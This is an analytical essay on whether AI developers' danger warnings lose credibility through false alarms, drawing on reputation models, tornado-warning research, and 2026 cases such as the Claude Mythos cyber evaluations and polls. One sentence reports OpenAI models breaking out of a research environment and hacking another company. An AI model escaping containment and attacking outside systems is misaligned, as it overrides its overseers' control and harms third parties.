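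It may be possible to check a warning about an AI model's capabilities even after the harm has been prevented. Keeping a model off the market prevents harm but doesn't remove the capability, so independent testers with access to the model could still check the developer's claims. When vaccination prevents an epidemic, there is nothing comparable to examine.

### When one firm's false alarm harms the others

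So far each developer has had its own reputation, but an audience that knows little about individual companies may judge all AI companies by a single shared reputation. One interviewed forecaster described this effect in another field: "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush."

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) explains how a group's past behavior can trap its members. In his model, people decide how far to trust someone before dealing with them. Some of those they meet are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who behave well only if they benefit from a good reputation. People only sometimes learn of past cheating, so a clean record is imperfect evidence, and they also judge someone by how the group as a whole has behaved.

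The same conditions can support two equilibria. If most of the group is honest, people trust a clean record, so opportunists behave honestly to keep theirs. If most of the group cheats, people distrust even a clean record, and opportunists have no reason to keep one.

Tirole then supposes that for one period cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. Good behaviour may not return afterwards, even though the old incentives do. Suppose 20% of the group are honest, 20% dishonest and 60% opportunists, a fifth of the members are replaced each period, and past cheating has a 50% chance of being visible. Even if every opportunist who joined after the shock behaved perfectly, a member with a clean record would have only a 47% chance of behaving honestly in the first period after it, then 57%, 64%, 70% and 73%. If people need slightly more than 70% before they extend trust, newcomers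 face four periods of suspicion because of cheating that happened before they joined. Opportunists who find that too long a wait will cheat from the start. The next generation then faces the same suspicion, and so on indefinitely.

In Tirole's example, one bad period can permanently ruin the group's reputation, and a single good period doesn't restore it. Tirole suggests that this may be why short crackdowns on corruption often achieve little, though he offers the point as an example, not a general law. In the abstract of the published version (1996), he attributes group stereotypes to this dependence on history rather than to a trait the members share.

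How much of this applies to AI developers depends on how well the audience can tell them apart. As Tirole points out, collective reputation would play no role if people could observe each individual's behaviour perfectly. The leading AI companies are few and well known, and each signs its own warnings, so the public can keep separate records if it cares to. Forgetting which company raised a false alarm would not by itself make the public ignore them all. If the public started with 50% trust in each of five companies, and remembered that one had raised a false alarm but not which, its trust in each would fall to about 42%, and it would still heed their warnings.

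The harm spreads further if people think that the companies share the same motives. Let c be the probability that all developers are of one kind, either all honest or all strategic, with each otherwise honest or not independently of the rest. After firm A's false alarm, the credibility of firm B, which has never said anything, is

9.1% × c + 50% × (1 − c)

This falls below 22.7% only when c is above about 67%. One firm's false alarm therefore always reduces the others' credibility, but it silences them only if the public was already fairly sure that the firms were all alike.

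A second false alarm from a different firm does more damage, because it also suggests that developers are alike. If c is 50%, A's false alarm leaves the other firms at about 30%, which is enough for the public to heed them. If B then gives a false alarm too, c rises to 63% and a third firm that has never warned anyone drops to 19%, so the public ignores its first warning.

In a second version of Tirole's model, the group can expel members, as a car maker can dismiss careless workers to protect its brand. AI companies can't expel a competitor, so a firm that suffers from another's false alarms can do little except distinguish itself.

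### What could break the trap

A public that ignores a warning takes no precautions, so a real danger will cause visible harm. Such a disaster seems the most likely event to make the public listen again, but it raises the developer's credibility only if a strategic developer might have stayed silent. In the table at the start of this section, strategic developers always warn, so a true warning leaves credibility at 9.1%. If they instead warn 40% of the time whatever the facts, a true warning raises it to 20%. The public should then heed the next warning if strategic developers keep warning at that rate, but not if they go back to warning every time.

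A disaster changes people's view of the danger more than their view of the speaker. The 2% prior might come from a public that thinks there is a 90% chance that one model in a hundred is dangerous and a 10% chance that eleven in a hundred are. One disaster raises the probability of the higher rate to 55% and the probability that the next model is dangerous to 6.5%. The public will now take precautions with every model, which ends the dangerous inaction, but warnings still won't affect what it does.

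The public can learn from independent evidence without waiting for a disaster. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert whose approval a project needs. If the project goes ahead, its outcome reveals something about the expert's ability, so an expert with a good income to protect may prefer to withhold approval forever. Nobody then learns anything, and even an able expert cannot prove their ability. If outside reports on the expert's other work keep arriving, the public eventually learns how able the expert is, but the losses from the delay remain. Approving a project is different from raising an alarm, but a developer that has stopped warning for fear of another false alarm is in a similar position. Regular outside testing of its models could give the public some evidence while the developer stays silent.

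More accurate tests can reduce the harm from false alarms, but they can also make each false alarm more damaging to the speaker's credibility. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model an authority that gets an imperfect signal of a threat and decides whether to evacuate a building. They conclude that more accurate detection can prevent large losses from the cry-wolf effect. Their game is played once, however, and the people in the building know how accurate the signal is. The drawback appears when the audience also doubts the speaker's honesty. If an honest developer gave false alarms in 1% of safe cases instead of 10%, it would make the mistake a tenth as often, but a single false alarm would cut its credibility from 50% to 1%. Similarly, Lukyanov and Vlasova find that when it is easier for clients to work hard on a project, its failure reflects worse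 on the expert who approved it, and the expert may stop giving approvals.

Publicity can make either trust or distrust last. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups whose members can send costly private reassurances before deciding whether to fight. If there is any chance that these messages leak, one public success can lock in permanent peace, and under the same conditions one public failure can lock in permanent distrust. Because the model is about costly messages and war, it can't be used to estimate the odds of either outcome for AI developers. It does suggest that a developer trying to win back an audience takes a risk by trying in public, because everyone will remember a failed attempt.

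A developer can limit that risk by starting with low-stakes claims. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse repeated cheap talk in which one party controls the stakes in *Starting small to communicate*. They find that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes start low and grow. A developer might first report on minor capabilities that outsiders can easily check. The public would learn something from a run of accurate reports, but less than it might hope, because even a strategic developer has every reason to be accurate while the stakes are small. In the two-round game above, a true report in the minor round raised the sender's credibility only from 50% to 61%.

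## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

In the last section's model, a single false alarm could be enough to make the public ignore a developer. But the model assumes that people remember every warning and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Researchers studying how real people respond to false alarms have mostly looked at weather warnings, especially tornado warnings, because so many of those are false.

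The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when a tornado is imminent or already on the ground, and advises people to take shelter at once. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that definition, 74% of warnings over a five-year period were false, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The honest developer in the running example has a similar record, with 98 of its 118 warnings (83%) false. Sheltering takes little time and may save a life, so a household that knew most warnings were false could still sensibly act on every one.

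### Tornado warnings in the field

False-alarm rates differ from place to place, so researchers can compare casualties in areas with higher and lower rates. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, did this for US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The national rate fell over those years, and they estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

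These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer whether people chose to shelter. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places soon after a tornado or a tornado warning, and 804 households told them what they had done. People were less likely to have taken protective action where the official false-alarm rate was higher. The reported coefficients imply that a rate ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking some protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the sample responded. The false-alarm rate was also calculated for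 each county rather than each household, so the 804 interviews allow a comparison of only 17 places, which differ in many other ways.

A larger survey found no such link. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states, the region where most US tornado deaths occur. Neither the county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had taken action. People who *believed* that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten percentage points in the rate they perceived. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown, and that forecasters should issue a warning when they are undecided. Simmons and Sutter, by contrast, estimated that false alarms add about as many casualties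 as short notice does, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

### What people notice and remember

The field results differ partly because people know very little about how often warnings are false, so they can't deliberately hold a bad record against a forecaster. Lim and colleagues' respondents put the false alarm rate at 39% on average, when the true average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual rates. In the telephone survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official rate in most of their areas was above 50%.

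People also have trouble keeping track of how often warnings are false. The Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely, but nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these spoke of being lied to. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said false alarms don't exist.

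People who trusted their local forecasters more also thought false alarms were rarer. A good record may earn trust, as the credibility models assume. But perceived false alarm rates were so weakly related to the actual rates that trust probably also affects how common people think false alarms are. For example, someone who likes the forecaster may remember a false alarm as a near miss.

It is unclear why the actual false-alarm rate predicted behaviour in the telephone survey when the perceived rate did not. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the rate, much as a driver slows at a bad junction without knowing how many accidents happen there. Or something else about those 17 places may explain why fewer people took shelter. Trainor and colleagues accept that the causal explanation is incomplete, and their data can't complete it.

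The studies also differed in how likely they were to detect an effect. For about 30% of the southeastern respondents, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. So many counties were near the top of the scale that the survey had little contrast between good and bad records. Simmons and Sutter had 19 years of data from the whole country, which is a reason to take their result seriously even though it is indirect. Trainor and colleagues called people soon after each event, when memories were fresh, but most of the events were real tornadoes, and a recent tornado may improve people's opinion of warnings. The southeastern respondents had to recall an earlier tornado, however long ago it happened.

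People who perceived more false alarms also acted more, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling. This may be because some people pay more attention to warnings, so they notice more of the false ones and are also readier to take shelter. If so, we can learn little from the finding about how false alarms affect any one person.

False alarms don't seem to make people angry. Lim and colleagues' respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, much less fear, and no significant difference in anger. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, while 44% said they would be more critical of it and 38% that they would second-guess it (respondents could agree with more than one statement). What people say they will do is weak evidence of what they do. When asked why they had not acted, though, 1,341 respondents said they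 had not thought the storm was a threat, 868 said an earlier experience suggested they were safe, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

The effect may be stronger when nobody can miss the false alarm. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam with a warning siren. In July 2020 a crew set off the siren by accident, and residents heard over a loudspeaker that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident who had tried to flee the first time said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. When the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. Yet the director of the town's senior centre said the episode had left her organisation better prepared. After a false missile alert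 in Hawaii in 2018, some people said they would take more precautions next time, while at least one said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again.

These are anecdotes, but it probably matters that, unlike with a tornado warning, everyone in Carnation heard the same siren and soon learned that the alarm was false. Repetition may matter too. According to PrepareCenter's briefing note, which distinguishes a single false alarm from a series, people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond just as well to the next one.

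### Laboratory decisions

In a laboratory, researchers can set the false-alarm rate and assign people to it at random, so differences between places no longer matter. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described early experiments of this kind in a 1984 book. He threatened volunteers with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

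*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a later experiment in which participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to choose whether to salt a town's roads. Leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if they froze, and some of the advice to salt was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. An aid that rarely gives false alarms doesn't advise salting in doubtful cases, so it misses some freezing nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

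*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) measured that benefit more closely. In the experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which the player either pays for protection or risks losing 100 tokens. In the version most like a danger warning, protection cost 75 tokens and the chance of a loss averaged 50%. The action threshold was therefore a 75% chance of a loss, so a player with no other information did best to take the risk. In each round, some students received plain advice, some the exact probability, some both and some neither. The table shows how often each group made the better choice.

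| What students saw | Paid for protection when that was better | Took the risk when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Advice and probability | 82% | 83% |

Advice to pay appeared only when the chance of a loss was at least 75%, so these warnings were far more reliable than tornado warnings. Students who saw only the advice still disregarded 38% of the warnings, while those who saw the probability disregarded 12%.

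Bolton and Katok trace much of this gap to the cry-wolf effect. They count as a false alarm any forecast that the outcome contradicted, including reassurance followed by a loss. In their regression, which also includes a version of the experiment with cheap protection, each false alarm lowered the odds that students would follow the next forecast that called for a change from the usual action. The odds fell by about 9% for students who had only advice and about 5% for those who also saw a probability. An instruction without a probability implies certainty, so it looks plainly wrong when no loss follows, whereas a forecast of 80% allows for that outcome.

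Errors did not reduce compliance with forecasts that supported the usual action. Bolton and Katok argue that people who lose faith in a forecast do what they would have done without one. Students who stopped listening took the risk when protection was expensive, but when it cost only 25 tokens they paid every time, protecting themselves more than they needed to. Lost credibility therefore leads to inaction only if people would have done nothing without a warning, as the public in the running example would with its 2% prior.

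In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained how they worked out the advice from the cost, the loss and the probability, but didn't show the students the probability itself. They found little evidence that the explanation was enough.

The most recent and largest of these experiments is reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024). Over ten imaginary seasons, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom decided how much of a 500-point endowment to pay for protection against extreme weather. An unprotected player who met an extreme season lost everything. Each forecast gave a probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received too many warnings and a third received too few. In the tenth season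 every group received accurate forecasts, but the players were not told this.

In that last season, participants whose earlier forecasts had been accurate offered an average of 330 points when they received a warning, while those who had seen many false alarms offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was small, and smaller than the forecasts' record justified. Extreme weather had followed about 75% of warnings in the accurate group and about 42% in the false-alarm group. A player who offered exactly the expected loss implied by those frequencies would have offered about 370 points in the accurate group and 210 in the other, a difference of 160 points instead of the actual 25. Nine seasons is a short time to learn, and participants could also see the stated probability, which influenced their offers much more than past forecast errors did.

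Missed dangers made people more careful. The group that had received too few warnings offered more than the accurate group in the tenth season, both when there was a warning (349 points against 330) and when there wasn't (202 against 170). Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected missed alarms to weaken the response to a warning by damaging trust in the whole system, as LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggested. It seems that after a source fails to warn of danger, people can become less reassured by the absence of a warning and still respond to the warnings it does give.

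### When the speaker gains from being believed

None of these forecasters had a motive to mislead. Experiments on cheap talk supply one, and they test the theory of babbling more directly.

In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang had people play a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game, with a sender biased towards higher actions. As the theory predicts, less information got through when the two sides' interests were further apart. But the messages revealed more about the truth than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and the receivers relied on them more than they should have, even when the conflict of interest left babbling as the only equilibrium. In their 2020 survey of the experimental literature, Blume, Lai and Lim describe such overcommunication as a common result.

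Some senders probably tell the truth because they dislike lying, as many of Chung and Harbaugh's subjects did. Others may not think far enough ahead to babble. Babbling requires both sides to reason through each round of exaggeration and discounting until messages carry no information, and many people stop after a step or two.

Full babbling therefore seems to be rare in the laboratory, even where it is the only equilibrium. In the forecasting experiments, too, people discounted the warnings but did not ignore them. Bolton and Katok's students bought protection 62% of the time when given bare advice to do so, compared with 22% for students in the same situations without a forecast. After nine seasons of unreliable forecasts, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' participants still offered 305 points with a warning and 170 without.

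We shouldn't assume this holds for large companies and long periods. Laboratory sessions last an hour or less and involve small sums (Bolton and Katok's students earned $17 on average). Senders in the laboratory can also learn to exploit trust, as Ettinger and Jehiel's did.

### How far this applies to AI warnings

Tornado forecasters and AI developers differ most in what they gain from an alarm. The Weather Service has nothing to sell, and after 2011 it worked to reduce false alarms even though people then got less notice. Average notice fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. A forecaster named Spann told the newspaper he had no problem with losing a little notice. The public therefore has good reason to treat the Weather Service's false alarms as honest mistakes.

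In the credibility model, people stop heeding warnings only because false alarms make them more suspicious that the speaker has a selfish motive. The tornado studies barely test this effect, since few people suspect the Weather Service of profiting from fear. The fact that people keep heeding tornado warnings after false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would keep heeding a company's. But some of Trainor and colleagues' respondents did associate false alarms with lies, and an audience that already doubts the speaker's motives would presumably do so more often.

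Tornado warnings also recur in much the same form. The southeastern respondents' counties had each received about 13 over five years, all for the same hazard and with the same recommended response. AI developers warn about different capabilities in different models, so the public has fewer comparable cases to learn from. People might treat each warning as a new question, which would protect the developer's credibility after a false alarm, or they might judge all the warnings by one memorable failure.

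A tornado warning soon expires, and people can then see whether it was right, but a warning about an AI model may stay in dispute for years. A perfect Bayesian would penalise an unresolved warning almost as heavily as a false one, as the last section's table showed. Real people seem to lose faith mainly over failures they notice, so an unresolved warning may reduce trust less than the Bayesian model predicts. But a developer's warning comes from a famous source, and journalists can bring it up again whenever nothing has happened. In that respect it is closer to the siren in Carnation than to a tornado warning that most people soon forget.

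The burden of responding also differs. A family loses a few minutes in the basement, while restricting an AI model may be a serious loss for its users and its maker. In Bolton and Katok's game, the cry-wolf effect was somewhat larger when the unusual forecast was a recommendation to pay for protection than when it was a recommendation not to. This suggests that people stop heeding burdensome warnings sooner, though the two versions of the game differed in other ways.

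The benefit of stating probabilities may not carry over to AI developers' warnings at all. It appeared in experiments where the numbers were honest or participants had no particular reason to think they weren't. If an audience suspects that a developer wants to cause alarm, it can doubt "80%" as easily as the word "dangerous".

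## Has the public stopped listening to AI developers?

If developers' warnings had become babble, a new one wouldn't change what people believe or do. The cleanest test would compare people who heard a warning with similar people who didn't. If the warnings were babble, the two groups would be equally worried and equally willing to take precautions.

Most of the evidence about AI companies is less direct and easy to misread. Distrust of developers isn't enough to establish babbling, since the public in the randomizer example acted on a warning even though it put the developer's credibility at only 20%. Widespread fear doesn't prove that people are listening to developers, either. If films, journalists or a recent accident had already pushed the prior above 2.5%, the public would want precautions whatever developers said.

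### Four kinds of alarm

People at AI companies raise the alarm in several ways, and an audience may heed one and ignore another.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Forecasts like this from executives are close to pure cheap talk, because they are easy to make and nobody can check them for years.

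Employees speak out too, and some resign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September 2026 with a widely read post saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of that happening within about ten years at 10%. Giving up a good job is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon offered little detail about how the disaster would happen and no evidence that it would.

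Capability findings are the results of tests on a particular model. Developers usually publish them in a long technical document called a system card or model card. Outsiders can repeat the tests if the developer gives them access.

The last kind is the disclosed incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Here the harm has already happened, and the victim can confirm it.

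In the strict sense, a danger warning is a statement about what a company's own model can do or will soon be able to do. Most forecasts of extinction concern the whole industry instead. But few listeners are likely to distinguish between the four, so an unconvincing forecast may make them trust a company's test results less.

### The charge that alarm is advertising

Many critics think AI companies warn of danger because it helps their business, though they disagree about whom the warnings are meant to impress. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) argued similarly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies have to justify enormous amounts of capital,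 and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argued that stories of rogue AI agents also generate press and impress investors.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the warnings are aimed at politicians. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies similarly talk about possible future harms to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. The best evidence offered is an open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, though none of them observed one.

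David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, alleges a different motive (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which here means frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

These two motives would lead to different behavior. In the earlier model, admiration from investors is part of h, the reward for the headline itself, and regulatory capture is part of g, which depends on the government acting. A company that wanted only h would warn loudly and resist regulation, while one that wanted capture would warn and then lobby for strict rules.

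Anthropic has supported regulation, so Sacks's version fits it better than the investor version. Amodei replied in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. If that is right, Anthropic gains less from regulatory capture than Sacks supposes.

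Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. A warning can be alarm and advertising at once, whether or not the speaker intends it.

However, an advertisement works only if somebody believes it. If warnings raise a company's valuation, investors must be treating them as evidence of how powerful the product is. The same warning therefore can't be both successful advertising and babble to the same listener. At most, investors are learning something from it while the public ignores it.

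It is hard to tell whether AI developers profit from their warnings. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Its warnings clearly haven't ruined it, but Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, so the company may have prospered despite its warnings rather than because of them. The investor Gavin Baker thinks the warnings do harm, and blames Amodei for feeding a public hostility that makes business difficult and adds to opposition to data centres. If Baker is right, the developer's cost of being believed, k, is substantial.

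Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had softened their predictions about job losses while their companies prepared to go public. That would be an odd time to soften them if alarm reliably attracted investors. But the change does little to make the executives more credible, because it suggests that they adjust what they say to suit their companies' needs.

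Amodei also denied that warnings had turned the public against AI. He blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of looking for new ways to cheat them. He added that honesty about risk is no worse for credibility than ignoring it, and may be better. He has an obvious interest in both claims and gave no data for either.

Some evidence suggests that the public distrusts the AI industry in general. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei conceded that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. The research firm Engagious tested optimistic messages on focus groups in the summer of 2026, and participants disbelieved many of the claims about health, food and the economy. People who discount the industry's promises as heavily as its warnings probably distrust the industry as a whole, and false alarms needn't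 have caused that distrust.

### Have developers cried wolf?

Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the speaker's technology. He writes that after years of it he cannot tell whether a newly announced catastrophe is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". He still believes that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he complains that exaggeration obscures those dangers. This is the inflation problem from the three-case model, in which developers give the same warning about impressive but harmless models as about dangerous ones.

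A warning can be a false alarm only if it is specific enough to turn out wrong. The letter of March 2023 asked for a pause but gave no date for a disaster. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years can't be proved wrong in the first year, and ten safe years would be only weak evidence against it. A call for regulation isn't a prediction. Several of the failed predictions that Jones lists are about spam, Mars and the metaverse rather than danger. Developers have therefore given fewer clear false alarms than the accusation implies.

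Vagueness doesn't protect a developer's credibility, though, since an unresolved warning can cost it almost as much as a false one.

The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. By the same reasoning, the running example's 2.5% threshold means that the public should tolerate 39 false alarms for each real danger. This argument works for an honest shepherd with poor eyesight, but it doesn't help the villagers decide whether the shepherd is honest.

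People who accuse AI developers of exaggerating danger usually cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. GPT-2 now looks weak, so people remember the delay as an absurd overreaction.

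But OpenAI had only postponed a release while it studied some fairly ordinary abuses. It had not predicted a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether the delay prevented any abuse. The episode is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives either way, because the company wasn't selling the model and lost little by waiting, while the announcement brought it a great deal of attention.

### Claude Mythos and its testers

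Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 was more costly and easier to check. The company had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it would not offer the model to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

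The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the British government's test results. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

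A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten.

Sceptics had evidence too. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security firm AISLE, reported that all eight other models tested, some small and cheap, had detected one of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after he had it scan cURL's code and it found one minor flaw.

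*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester, weighs these findings. AISLE had shown its models the relevant code and hinted at what to look for. When another firm, Semgrep, gave publicly available models whole files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either of the two flaws. cURL is among the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Mythos achieved the most serious result on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, did so on one or two.

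The review concludes that Mythos probably was much better than other models at discovering and exploiting unknown flaws, but not much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in general. Anthropic's warning was therefore largely right about the skill it named, but people who thought it meant Mythos was far ahead at every kind of hacking read too much into it.

Some of the critics also had interests at stake. AISLE sells an AI system that finds software flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who relied on AISLE's research when he called Mythos marketing hype, advises the company. A listener who discounts Anthropic's claims because it has something to sell should discount these critics' claims too.

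On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this came less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had added restrictions on hacking and sensitive biology, and it kept a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders. The release is compatible with the earlier warning if the new safeguards worked. But an outsider can't judge safeguards from an announcement, and anyone who already suspected that the warning was a stunt could take the release as confirmation.

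### What the polls can show

In 2026 several pollsters asked Americans about the gravest risks of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers fear of AI and trust in the people who run AI companies. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) compares the belief that AI could cause human extinction with political priorities. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* tracks concern since 2023.

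| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none at all, 29% not so much |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
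| The Argument | Same poll | The voter's two top issues | 6% included AI |
| YouGov | 2023 and September 2026; US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42%, then 61%; conservatives 45%, then 44% |

The results vary widely with the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that something "could potentially" happen, and 73% were. The Argument asked whether it was likely, and 27% thought so. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% could reasonably be concerned about it and still consider it unlikely. In the running example, a 3% chance of danger is enough to justify precautions, so the question about concern may be a better measure of readiness to act. But it also invites agreement, because asking people how concerned they are suggests there is something to be concerned about.

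In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, and got a lower figure. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and 74% have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, so at least 47% must be in both groups. These views are compatible. Many people may be afraid of AI because they distrust the people building it. They may also distrust a company's reassurances but believe its warnings, since admitting danger seems to go against the company's interest.

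The 45% who have no trust at all may still find developers somewhat credible, because Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, which includes whether executives are greedy or care about ordinary people. A person can think an executive is greedy and still expect to learn something from a published test result.

If developers' warnings were frightening people, we might expect fear to rise over a year full of them. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, after the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53%. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the March poll of 1,397 adults a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point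 change is well within sampling error.

The warnings may still have had an effect. Daily life is mostly a matter of jobs, schools and privacy, and someone who fears an AI disaster can still expect AI to be useful in those areas until the disaster happens. The average could also stay steady if a warning frightened some listeners and convinced others that it was a sales pitch, because the two reactions could cancel out.

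Rising concern is just as hard to interpret. Concern among liberals rose by 19 points in three years, but over the same period AI systems improved enormously, millions of people began using them, and AI became a partisan subject. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) documents another increase, but young people may be worrying mainly about work. To measure a warning's effect, pollsters would need to know what the same people would have believed without it, which they can't learn from repeated national polls.

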